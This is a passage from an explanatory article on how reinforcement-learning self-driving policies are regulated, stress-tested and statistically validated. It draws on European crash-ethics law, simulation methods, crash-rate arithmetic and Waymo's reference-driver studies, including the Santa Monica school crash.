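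Germany made part of this binding in 2021. Section 1e of its Road Traffic Act requires a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to avoid and reduce harm, and to give human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The section doesn't specify whether the system may consider how many people would be endangered. It also doesn't mention fault, so it's unclear whether the system may use a responsibility term like Geisslinger's, although stepping into the road is an action, not a personal characteristic in the usual sense.

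An expert group advising the European Commission issued 20 non-binding recommendations in 2020. As Geisslinger and colleagues describe them, the experts treated dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management and wanted pedestrians and cyclists to have protection similar to that of other road users. The EU's binding 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles repeats the ban on weighing personal characteristics and adds that the car must not put the lives of people inside it above the lives of people outside. A manufacturer could hardly defend the original Mercedes position under that rule.

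The United States initially asked much less of developers. In September 2016, NHTSA asked them to certify that they had considered ethics, according to the World Economic Forum article. The article expresses doubt that regulators can do much more while nobody agrees on the answer.

The European rules thus combine parts of all three options. They prohibit a few choices in unavoidable crashes, call for less harm overall, and leave the formula to the manufacturer. The ban on considering personal characteristics means that a car will sometimes misjudge which manoeuvre does less harm, because it must ignore age and older people are more likely to die in a comparable crash. German lawmakers accepted these less accurate predictions in return for equal treatment.

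### Can a learned policy be shown to ignore age and sex?

An inspector can check a written formula for banned terms by reading it. A policy trained by reward is harder to inspect. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser explain in *When Engineering Meets Economics* that programmers steer reinforcement learning by outcomes rather than by specifying behaviour. The ban concerns how the car reaches its decision, which the reward doesn't directly control.

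The most convincing way to prove that a policy doesn't directly use a person's age or sex is to withhold that information from it. Li and Okhrin's policy receives the relative positions and speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and of the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists, and has no input for age or sex. Older people tend to walk more slowly, though, and the policy may treat slow walkers differently. That could be legitimate, since a slow walker stays in the road longer, but it would affect older people more than others.

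This proof isn't possible for a policy that works from camera images, because the images show a person's apparent age and sex. Removing every term about age from the reward doesn't rule out the use of age either, since the network may have learned a pattern from its training scenes. Developers can test for this by changing only a pedestrian's apparent age, in the same way that they swap a pedestrian for a cyclist. If the car's command never changes in 3,000 randomly chosen pairs of scenes, they can be 95% confident that it would change in fewer than about 0.1% of similar scenes. Even a perfect result would cover only the kinds of scene tested, so the test has to include unavoidable crashes, where the ban applies and where a policy that ignores age in easy traffic may not do so.

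Developers want the car to notice children and slow down, because a child beside the road is more likely than an adult to run out. The German ban allows this, since it applies only once the car can't avoid endangering somebody. But a single network handles both situations, so what it has learned about children may also affect its choice in a crash. Developers could let the policy use everything it detects in ordinary driving, then hand over to a simple fallback when no safe manoeuvre remains. If the fallback receives only positions, speeds and the type of road user, an inspector can confirm from its inputs that it doesn't weigh a child against an adult. The inspector would still have to check that the handover happens when it should.

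## Testing how predictable the policy is before release

Nobody can tell from a large network's weights when the car will swerve, so developers have to put the policy in many situations and record what it does. It makes sense to start with single scenes in simulation, which are easy to repeat, and to estimate crash rates afterwards.

### Scenes that shade from easy to impossible

Testers first build families of scenes that differ in only a few numbers. For the pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, four speeds and six distances give 24 scenes. The reaction time and brakes assumed earlier determine in which of these scenes braking is enough to avoid a collision.

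| Speed | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m | 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | Hits | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 25 mph | Hits | Hits | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 30 mph | Hits | Hits | Hits | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 40 mph | Hits | Hits | Hits | Hits | Hits | Stops |

The car can stop in 13 of the scenes, so a collision there is a failure. In the other 11, braking only lowers the impact speed, and testers record which manoeuvre the policy chooses and how hard the car hits. Testers should run the scenes near the boundary between these two groups most often. For example, a car travelling at 30 mph with 15 metres to stop needs about 30 centimetres more.

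Some scenes should also start several seconds earlier, so that they test whether the policy slows down near the van.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a general way to order such a family of scenes by difficulty. Scene A is harder than scene B if every response that is safe in A is also safe in B. As the scenes get harder, the set of safe responses shrinks until none is left. Many test methods go past that point without detecting it, and then count a crash the car could not have avoided as the car's failure.

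Testers can also make the opposite mistake and pass a car that was only lucky. Li and colleagues describe two cars heading for the same merge at the same speed, which collide only if their distances from the merge differ by 10 metres or less. If each car starts at a random distance of up to 100 metres, a car that ignores traffic will pass 81% of the tests. A useful test scene is therefore one in which the car will crash unless it changes what it is doing.

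Testers can then measure coverage, the share of planned scenes they have run. Even full coverage leaves out anything that isn't in the table, such as 12 metres, rain or a second pedestrian. To draw conclusions about scenes they haven't run, testers often assume that a car that copes with a hard scene will cope with easier ones. They also assume that a car that completes a manoeuvre safely would have done so from any point along it.

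Li and colleagues tested both assumptions on eight openly available autopilots. All four end-to-end systems violated the first by crashing in some easier scenes after passing harder ones, at rates between 1.7% and 7.3% in the affected types of scene. One of the four systems built from separate modules also violated it. Seven of the eight violated the second assumption when braking. Apollo, for example, needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it started at that speed than when it had just slowed to it from 30 m/s. These faults aren't peculiar to reinforcement learning, since the eight include conventional software, but they mean a coverage figure is a weaker guarantee than it seems.

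Counting failures can also be misleading, because many of them may be near-duplicates. Li and colleagues report that one automatic generator produced 330 scenes with 52 accidents, but only four of the accidents were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that had no bearing on how the car should drive.

### The same scene a hundred times

Next, testers repeat each scene with small random errors in what the car senses, and count how often the manoeuvre changes. Entropy turns the counts into one number. If the policy chooses manoeuvre $i$ in a share $p_i$ of the runs, the entropy in bits is

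$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose the car brakes in 92 runs and swerves in 8. Braking contributes 0.92 × 0.120 = 0.11 and swerving contributes 0.08 × 3.644 = 0.29, so the entropy is 0.40 bits. A car that always did the same thing would score 0, and an even split between two manoeuvres would score 1.

A hundred runs give only a rough estimate of the entropy. With 8 swerves in 100 runs, the true swerve rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, which puts the entropy between 0.24 and 0.61 bits. The estimate also depends on how testers classify the manoeuvres, because counting a 10-centimetre drift as a swerve would raise it.

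A policy can have low entropy and still drive badly. One that accelerates towards the pedestrian in all 100 runs has an entropy of 0, the best possible score. Testers therefore also need to record the harm in each run and examine the rare manoeuvre separately, since the 8 swerves may do more damage than the 92 stops.

The random errors have to resemble real ones. If each of ten successive camera frames has an independent position error of about 50 centimetres, the errors largely cancel, and their average is only about 16 centimetres off. A real sensor may misplace a cyclist by the same 50 centimetres in all ten frames, which is much more likely to change the car's decision.

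Sometimes the simulator causes results to change between runs. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant differences between repeated runs in CARLA with the same starting conditions and events. A study summarised in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) found that a third of its driving scenarios in CARLA might give inconsistent results because of the simulator.

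As a simple control, testers can run the scene repeatedly with no added sensor error. If the policy always executes its most probable action and the outcome still varies, the variation comes from the simulator or the surrounding software. Testers can also run the scene in a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) explains that results should be more reliable when two simulators agree, although both can make the same mistake.

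### Finding where the choice flips

The entropy shows that a scene is close to a flip, but not which input is responsible. To find it, testers change one input at a time, such as the pedestrian's distance, and hold the others fixed. If the car swerves at 10 metres and brakes at 20, they try 15, then keep halving the remaining interval. Ten more runs locate the flip to within a centimetre.

A good driver brakes in some scenes and steers in others, so a flip isn't a fault in itself. It is a concern when it lies within the sensors' usual error. Suppose that error has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres and the flip is 28 centimetres from the pedestrian's true position. The measured position will then fall on the other side of the flip about 8% of the time, which would account for the 8 swerves in 100.

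The halving method assumes that the outcome flips between safe and unsafe only once, but in real systems it can flip several times. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), an earlier study by Li and colleagues, reports lane-change tests of CARLA's own autopilot across a grid of two distances to other vehicles. With one distance at 50 metres, the autopilot held back safely when the other was 13.1 metres or less, crashed at every tested value from 13.8 to 20 metres, and changed lanes safely from 20.6 metres. A tester who tried only 10 and 21.2 metres would have seen two safe results and missed the crashes between them.

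The same grid has an isolated safe region. With the second distance at 19.4 metres, the autopilot changed lanes safely when the first distance was between 35 and 45 metres, but crashed at 50 metres and beyond, even though it had more room. A coarse grid is therefore a better starting point than halving, which testers can use later to locate each boundary more precisely.

Changing one input at a time also misses effects that appear only when two inputs change together, and testers may not think to vary an input that should be irrelevant. Li and colleagues describe how LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When they added a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both, although the second car should have made no difference. Other autopilots have passed a scene and then failed it when testers rotated the whole layout on the map.

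### Retraining from new random settings

The tests so far concern one trained network. To measure how much its behaviour depends on chance, developers retrain it with the same reward, simulator and algorithm but different random seeds. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) reports five such training runs for each of several methods, in which a simulated truck had to cross a junction with a blocked view. With one ordinary method, the five policies crashed in 10.8% of 1,000 test drives on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points.

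An average can hide large differences, even when results look as consistent as these. Two policies that each crash on 108 of the same 1,000 drives may crash on the same 108 or on entirely different ones. Developers should compare the policies scene by scene and count how often a pair chooses different manoeuvres. If four of five policies brake and one swerves, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree.

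The policies can also behave consistently but dangerously. Policies trained by this method drove past the blind corner at full speed whenever they detected no crossing traffic. This came from the training objective rather than an unlucky run, since such traffic was rare and driving at full speed gave a higher average return. The simulated cars didn't brake for the truck, so the crash rate was higher than it would be in real traffic. When training concentrated on the worse half of possible outcomes instead, the crash rate fell to 0.1%, but the average crossing took 24 seconds instead of about 16.

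Five runs are too few to reliably find an uncommon result. If one training run in ten produces a policy that swerves, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will show it. Developers would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. At DriveRL's 21 hours per run, that would take about 25 days if the runs were done one after another. Developers could reduce the training time by retraining only the part of the system that chooses manoeuvres.

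If training runs with the same reward produce networks that behave differently, the reward doesn't fully determine what the car learns to do, and the next software update may change its behavior. Changing the algorithm can also change the behavior, as it did for the two braking policies in the three-vehicle study. Disagreement between runs doesn't make the released car erratic, because the company releases only one of the networks.

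### What disagreement between networks reveals

Several networks trained together can also detect unfamiliar situations while the car drives. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, ten networks start from different random settings, and each stores a different random half of the training experience. All ten predict the return from stopping, cruising or going. Their predictions converge in situations similar to many they have trained on, but spread out in unfamiliar ones because training has not corrected the differences they started with.

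Suppose the variance threshold is 1 and five such networks predict returns of 7.9, 8.1, 8.0, 8.2 and 7.8 for crossing a junction. The variance is 0.02, so the car goes. At another junction they predict 9, 2, 7, −4 and 6. The variance is 21.2, so the car follows a backup policy regardless of the average. In the study, this meant stopping before the junction if the car still could. The study trained its networks with crossing cars that had target speeds of up to 15 m/s, then raised the limit gradually to 25 m/s. The networks' disagreement could separate familiar situations from unfamiliar ones.

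The method fails when all the networks are wrong in the same way. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) points out that networks trained to predict what the car will observe next may agree even when a vehicle is hidden from view. For example, on a quiet street with a cyclist behind a van, every network may correctly predict that the next image will look like the last one, so comparing their predictions gives no warning of the cyclist.

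Shared training has the same effect. If the simulator contains a false cue, such as hazard lights that always mean a parked van, all ten networks will probably learn it and agree with one another. The risk is probably greater in designs that share part of the network to save computation. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, uses several small output networks with the same encoder, so if the encoder discards the information about a cone, none of the outputs can recover it.

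That study also measures disagreement between the networks in two ways. One compares their whole range of predicted returns. The other compares only their predictions for the worst outcomes, which seems more relevant to crashes, because networks with similar predictions for a normal crossing may have different predictions for how badly it could go.

Developers have to test the alarm like any other detector. They can leave a condition such as snow out of training, then measure how often disagreement exceeds the threshold in snow and in familiar scenes. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means an unnecessary intervention about every 17 minutes for a car that makes one decision a second.

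### Searching for crashes automatically

All these tests start from scenes that somebody chose. Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to make the car crash. The adversary controls things the car can't, such as a pedestrian's movements and sensor errors. Any car will crash if a pedestrian moves erratically enough, so *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) defines the aim as finding the most likely sequence of events that ends in a crash.

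Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted the method from aircraft collision-avoidance systems. A simulated car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph, and the adversary's reward at each step is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car has hit a pedestrian} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if time runs out without a crash} \\ -\ln(1+M_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

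where $d$ is the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end, and $M_t$ measures how far the adversary's latest action departs from normal behaviour. Twenty steps with $M_t = 4$ cost only 32 points, so any crash is better for the adversary than none. Among crashes, it prefers the one that needs the least unusual behaviour. The distance term helps it learn before its first success, because getting closer reduces the penalty.

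The adversary found the weakness that Koren and colleagues had knowingly left in their simple driving model. The model did not respond to pedestrians until they were in the road, so it could react too late to people moving quickly from the kerb.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find crashes the car could not have avoided and to find the same type of failure repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures.

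#### A commercial truck

Most demonstrations used simple driving models, but *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied the search to a commercial trucking system in simulation. A vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway, and the adversary adds errors to where the truck perceives that vehicle to be.

They compared adaptive stress testing with purely random errors and with a second search method, diffusion-based failure sampling. The diffusion method starts with random error sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on those, and repeats the process with sequences that the model generates.

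| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | No collisions |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The 94.6% measures how good the adversary is at causing crashes, not how often the truck would crash in service. The log-probabilities in the last column differ by nearly 1,400, which means that the errors adaptive stress testing found were vastly less likely than those the diffusion method found. Adaptive stress testing also settled on one pattern of failure, while the diffusion method found more varied ones. A developer with limited time would learn more from the diffusion method's nine collisions than from several hundred versions of the same very unlikely error.

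Warner and colleagues then calculated the deceleration needed to prevent each of the nine collisions and compared it with the truck's maximum of 7 m/s². Four collisions needed more than that and counted as unavoidable, and the other five were failures of the planner. For a vehicle closing at 10 m/s, the required deceleration is 10²/(2 × gap), which is 5 m/s² with a 10-metre gap and 8.3 m/s² with a 6-metre gap. The label therefore depends on which moment before the crash testers use for the calculation, and a crash that is unavoidable at 6 metres may still be the planner's fault for letting the gap shrink.

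They also looked for patterns in 300 failures from adaptive stress testing, using a statistical method that reduces many error sequences to a few typical shapes. The failures fell into three groups, and errors along the road mattered more than errors across it. Grouping failures this way is more useful to engineers than a list of 300 crashes because it shows them recurring errors they can fix, such as a misjudgement of distance.

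Methods of searching for failures are still changing. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) divides the search among several cooperating programs, which raised the number of failures found on a simulated highway from 12 to 52 per 100 scenarios. At a roundabout it also beat a single program, but its advantage over several programs working separately depended on the environment. *Dynasto* (2026) argues that testers need failures that are plausible and different from each other, as well as numerous. If a search finds nothing, the car may be safe or the adversary may be weak, so testers should first check that the adversary can find faults they have planted.

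### From finding crashes to estimating how often they happen

A stress test can't give a crash rate, because its adversary makes dangerous situations far more common than they are on real roads. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) also use an adversary in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, but they keep track of how much it distorts the traffic. Most surrounding vehicles behave as they do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability learned by a neural network.

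The crash rate in normal traffic is then

$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, $P(x_i)$ is the probability of that test's events in normal traffic, and $q(x_i)$ is their probability in the altered traffic. Suppose a driver normally cuts in at a given moment once in 10,000 times, but the adversary makes it happen once in 10. Each crash that follows counts as only 0.0001/0.1, or a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 tests produce 20 such crashes, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or one in 50,000.

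Like a driving policy, the adversary has too few dangerous moments to learn from. Dense reinforcement learning deletes the harmless moments from the training data and joins up the critical ones, so a reward at the end of a drive is credited to the few decisions that led to it. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the adversary learned to cause crashes. An adversary trained in the ordinary way on all the data made no progress.

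Estimating the crash rate to within 30% for a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway took about 190 million runs in normal traffic and about 91,000 with the dense method, roughly 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues checked the result by running about 234 million drives in normal simulated traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times more frequent in the altered traffic, but after weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed with those in normal traffic within the precision of the tests. The distributions of crash severity and near misses also matched.

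The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks in Michigan while a computer fed it simulated traffic. The crash estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one, while normal traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each. The largest claimed speed-up, about 100,000 times, comes from these tests. Nobody can check that figure directly, because doing so would take more than 20 million runs on a test track.

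The estimate is only as accurate as the model of normal traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the true rate of crashes caused by cut-ins is twice the estimate. The adversary must also give every event that could cause a crash some chance of happening, or the estimate will be too low. Feng and colleagues varied traffic and road layout, but not weather or temporary changes such as roadworks, so their method would not have revealed a weakness like the one Waymo's cars showed at closed freeway lanes.

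### Three divided by the number of miles

Real driving avoids the modelling problem, but serious crashes are so rare that it takes an enormous amount of it. Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a death and the true rate is $p$ deaths per mile. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

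$$p_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to US roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. If one death occurred during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

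Even that only shows that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. To measure their death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a fleet has to record about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² = 96. At the human rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles. Less serious events are easier to measure because they happen more often.

| Event | US rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | Event-free miles needed | Miles to measure the rate within 20% |
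|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Developers can therefore estimate a fleet's injury rate long before its death rate. But a fleet with few minor crashes can still be prone to rare, severe ones, so the injury rate is an imperfect guide to the death rate.

The rule also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, but Li and colleagues note that a car can follow another down a highway for a long way without a conflict. They would rather count conflicts than distance. The rule further assumes that the software stays the same. A release that changes how the car predicts other people can alter its crash rate, so miles driven by the old version don't fully count for the new one.

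The same arithmetic applies to simulated tests. Warner and colleagues' 2,000 random runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is probably below 3/2,000, or 0.15% per cut-in. At that rate, a truck that met ten such cut-ins a day would crash about every 67 days. The truck may be much safer than that, but 2,000 runs are too few to show it.

### Does the simulator match the road?

These numbers are why developers rely on simulation, which also lets them change one detail of a recorded drive. For example, Waymo's engineers can use its generative simulator to check whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead. But driving a billion simulated miles without a death puts an upper limit on the death rate in the simulator, and how well that limit applies to real roads depends on how closely the simulator matches them.

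Critics doubt that developers know this well enough. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that using simulated data to both build and validate such models will lead to deaths. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asked, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?"

Waabi, a self-driving truck developer, has published one answer. In *Simulator realism* (2025), its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, describes recording a real drive, building a copy of the scene in simulation and letting the same software drive there. The realism score compares the two paths:

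$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100$$

Waabi's simulator scored 99.7% for realism. Comparing each simulated drive with the matching real drive is much better than comparing overall statistics. For example, a simulator could reproduce the right number of hard stops even if the truck brakes for nonexistent pedestrians in simulation and for scraps of tyre on the real road.

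The score is good evidence that the truck drives almost the same way in both settings during the manoeuvres tested. The five manoeuvres that Urtasun shows score between 99.0% and 99.8%. All are ordinary highway driving, such as changing lanes for a vehicle on the shoulder or letting others merge. They don't include emergencies, many of which developers can't safely stage with real people to obtain a matching pair.

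A high average can also hide a rare, large error. If 99 scenes score 99.9% and one scores 79.9%, the average is 99.7%. The low-scoring scene may be the one where the simulated truck stops and the real one doesn't. Developers should therefore report the worst scores and the kinds of scene they came from.

Urtasun doesn't specify what the 0.3% is a percentage of. If it is the length of the drive, the simulator would be off by 1.5 metres over 500 metres. That hardly matters on an open highway. But if the simulator predicts that a car braking at 8 m/s² will stop just short of a pedestrian, and the car needs another 1.5 metres, it hits her at 11 mph. The same score can therefore be good enough for testing lane changes but not emergency stops.

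Other developers don't publish a comparable figure, according to Axios, although Waymo says its internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date. Waymo also says simulated and supervised miles can't replace driverless miles, because driverless operation "reveals novel situations" that simulations and human supervisors may hide. That is a reason to expand driverless service slowly, since other road users share the risk when a car encounters those situations.

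Track tests can narrow the gap between simulation and real driving before release. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a real truck driving on a closed track while software inserts simulated road users into its camera and lidar data. The truck's brakes, tyres and computing delays are real, and nobody is in danger if it fails to stop. The simulated road users still move as their programmers expect, so the test is a better check of how the truck responds than of how real traffic behaves.

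Developers could use such a track to check the predictions they rely on. If the simulator predicts that the truck will switch from swerving to braking at 14 metres, they can place a simulated pedestrian at 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 metres and repeat each test. If the real truck switches at 16 metres instead, the simulator has an error that would change who gets hit, even though it may barely affect an average realism score.

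## Judging real crashes and deciding on release

Once a car drives on public roads, its developer can study real crashes as well as simulated ones. A good human driver might have crashed too, so a crash alone doesn't show that the car drove badly. Investigators therefore often simulate the same situation with a reference driver, a model of a competent, attentive human, and compare the two outcomes.

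### A model driver who is always watching

Waymo's best-documented reference driver is NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"). Modeling this driver requires specifying how quickly it responds and how it brakes and steers.

The response time is the harder part because people react sooner when the danger is obvious. Some rules ignore this and assume a fixed delay. Waymo's analysts instead look at recorded crashes and near misses and mark when the first surprising cue appeared, such as a car ahead starting to slow, and when the cue had become clear enough to show that the driver's first expectation was wrong. A statistical model then predicts the response time from the interval between these two moments.

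After that delay, NIEON brakes. Its deceleration rises over about a quarter of a second to 8.3 m/s², a figure the team took from human emergency braking. The simulation also tests braking while swerving left or right, and discards any swerve that would take the car off the road or into a kerb.

NIEON models a driver's response only from the moment danger appears, starting at the speed and position of the car under test. This allows a fair comparison of emergency reactions, but it can't show whether the car should have been going more slowly.

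A car that reacts faster than a person may be able to avoid a crash that NIEON can't, so such a crash isn't necessarily unavoidable.

### Fatal crashes in Chandler, run again

Waymo tried the method on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where it already ran a taxi service. Its researchers requested records of all 107 fatal collisions there from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the work. The first study, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used the 72 crashes that suited their simulator. The researchers replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software and reran each crash.

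The researchers separated the initiator, who made the first unexpected move, from the responder, who had to react to it. The software avoided all 52 crashes when it took the initiator's place. This shows only that it didn't repeat those drivers' mistakes, such as running a red light. The test couldn't reveal mistakes that the software might make but human drivers rarely do.

The 39 responder cases were harder. The software avoided 20 of them without an urgent manoeuvre, and in three others another vehicle still hit its car from behind. The remaining 16 needed emergency braking or steering. A second study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, ran NIEON through the same 16.

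| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the crash | 12 | 10 |
| Crashed, with a lower risk of serious injury than in the original | 4 | 5 |
| Crashed, with no reduction in risk | 0 | 1 |
| Overall cut in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The software avoided two more crashes than NIEON, both at junctions. The software and NIEON each avoided all seven conflicts that involved pedestrians, cyclists or head-on traffic. The software did better mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of NIEON's six crashes, the model hadn't begun to brake or swerve before impact.

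In one of those six, NIEON did slightly worse than the actual human driver, who had been travelling just below the speed limit. NIEON started at the same speed as Waymo's car, which was driving at the limit, and did not slow down in time to make up the difference.

These studies date from 2021 and 2022, so they are weak evidence about the software Waymo runs now. The reconstructions are still useful because Waymo can test each new release on them.

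### A reference driver that can plan ahead

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called Reference Driver (ReD), developed with researchers at Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The model tracks another vehicle's possible movements, at first giving more weight to those in which the vehicle obeys the rules. When traffic departs from the model's predictions, it adds up a measure of surprise from moment to moment. It keeps to its plan until the total passes a threshold, then makes a new one.

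NIEON can compare only a limited number of new plans, because people can't consider many in an emergency. It also includes a 0.2-second delay for moving a foot between the pedals. Its plan scores count safety margins as well as collisions, so it can drive cautiously before anything has gone wrong. This early caution is the part of its driving that NIEON copies from the car under test.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, one where a car ahead brakes and one where an oncoming car crosses the centre line. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, where a car fails to give way at a junction. They report that the model closely reproduced when people reacted and which manoeuvres they chose. None of the three situations involved a pedestrian, so the published evidence doesn't yet show how well ReD would work for judging a car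 passing a school. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers could test this.

### The crash in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo says its peer-reviewed model shows that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if Waymo is right, the car's quick reaction probably spared her a worse injury.

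The claim is plausible. If the car and the human had both braked the way NIEON does and reached her at the same point, the car would have needed to start braking only about a quarter of a second earlier. But outsiders can't check the claim properly, because Waymo's post doesn't name the model or give the distances and response time behind the 14 mph figure.

#### Seventeen miles an hour beside a school

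*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), from the US safety regulator NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in the seconds before the girl appeared. The car was close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

Waymo's comparison doesn't account for the possibility that a more careful human might have been driving more slowly. It describes a human "in this same situation", which appears to mean one already travelling at 17 mph, and NIEON would start at that speed too.

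On a rough estimate, a car driving 2 mph more slowly would have stopped short of her. With the reaction time and brakes assumed in the earlier stopping-distance examples, a car needs about 5.4 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, but only about 4.8 metres to stop completely from 15 mph.

The lower speed wasn't legally required at that spot. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the limit there was 25 mph, and a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Gentle acceleration over that distance would take a car from 15 to 17 mph, so the car's speed before braking doesn't show that it had exceeded 15 mph inside the zone. The crash does raise the question of whether the car should keep driving cautiously beyond the zone, since children can run into the road there too.

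#### Where the accounts differ

NHTSA wrote in January that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. In March, NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, wrote instead that five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane, and that the girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. A queue at a stop sign is a weaker warning than a double-parked car, but outside a school in the morning a careful driver would expect some car doors to open.

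The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* reported that witnesses called 911, while the NTSB says a Waymo remote agent in Michigan made the call, though both could be true. Santa Monica police said the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Where she crossed matters for legal responsibility, but a developer has to expect children to cross away from crosswalks and crossing guards.

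The NTSB confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no speed at impact, and it hadn't determined a probable cause when it published its account. NHTSA has since asked Waymo how it maps school zones, how its cars recognise groups of children, and what decisions led to the collision. The public copy of Waymo's reply leaves out the answers. Nothing in these documents connects the crash to reinforcement learning.

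### 270 million miles against the average driver

A single crash with minor injuries is weak evidence about a fleet's safety. In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, or 841 fewer, regardless of who was at fault. It also reported 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, or 55 fewer.

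By these figures, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about 183. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, the counts are about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo's cars.

A count of 183 is large enough to be fairly reliable, but a count of 3 could easily have been 1 or 7. By the usual statistical formula, a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over this distance. The true reduction in serious crashes could therefore be from about 85% to 99%, before allowing for errors in the human figure.

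The record doesn't yet show whether the cars cause or prevent deaths. At the national death rate used earlier, 270 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths. If Waymo's cars had also been involved in three deaths, their true rate could be anywhere between one-fifth and three times the national rate.

With so few deaths, the circumstances of each one matter too. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data* found one death in the reports of Waymo collisions from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, then an oncoming car hit the motorcyclist and drove off. A count that ignores fault includes this death, although better driving by the Waymo car might not have prevented it.

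#### Who the cars are compared with

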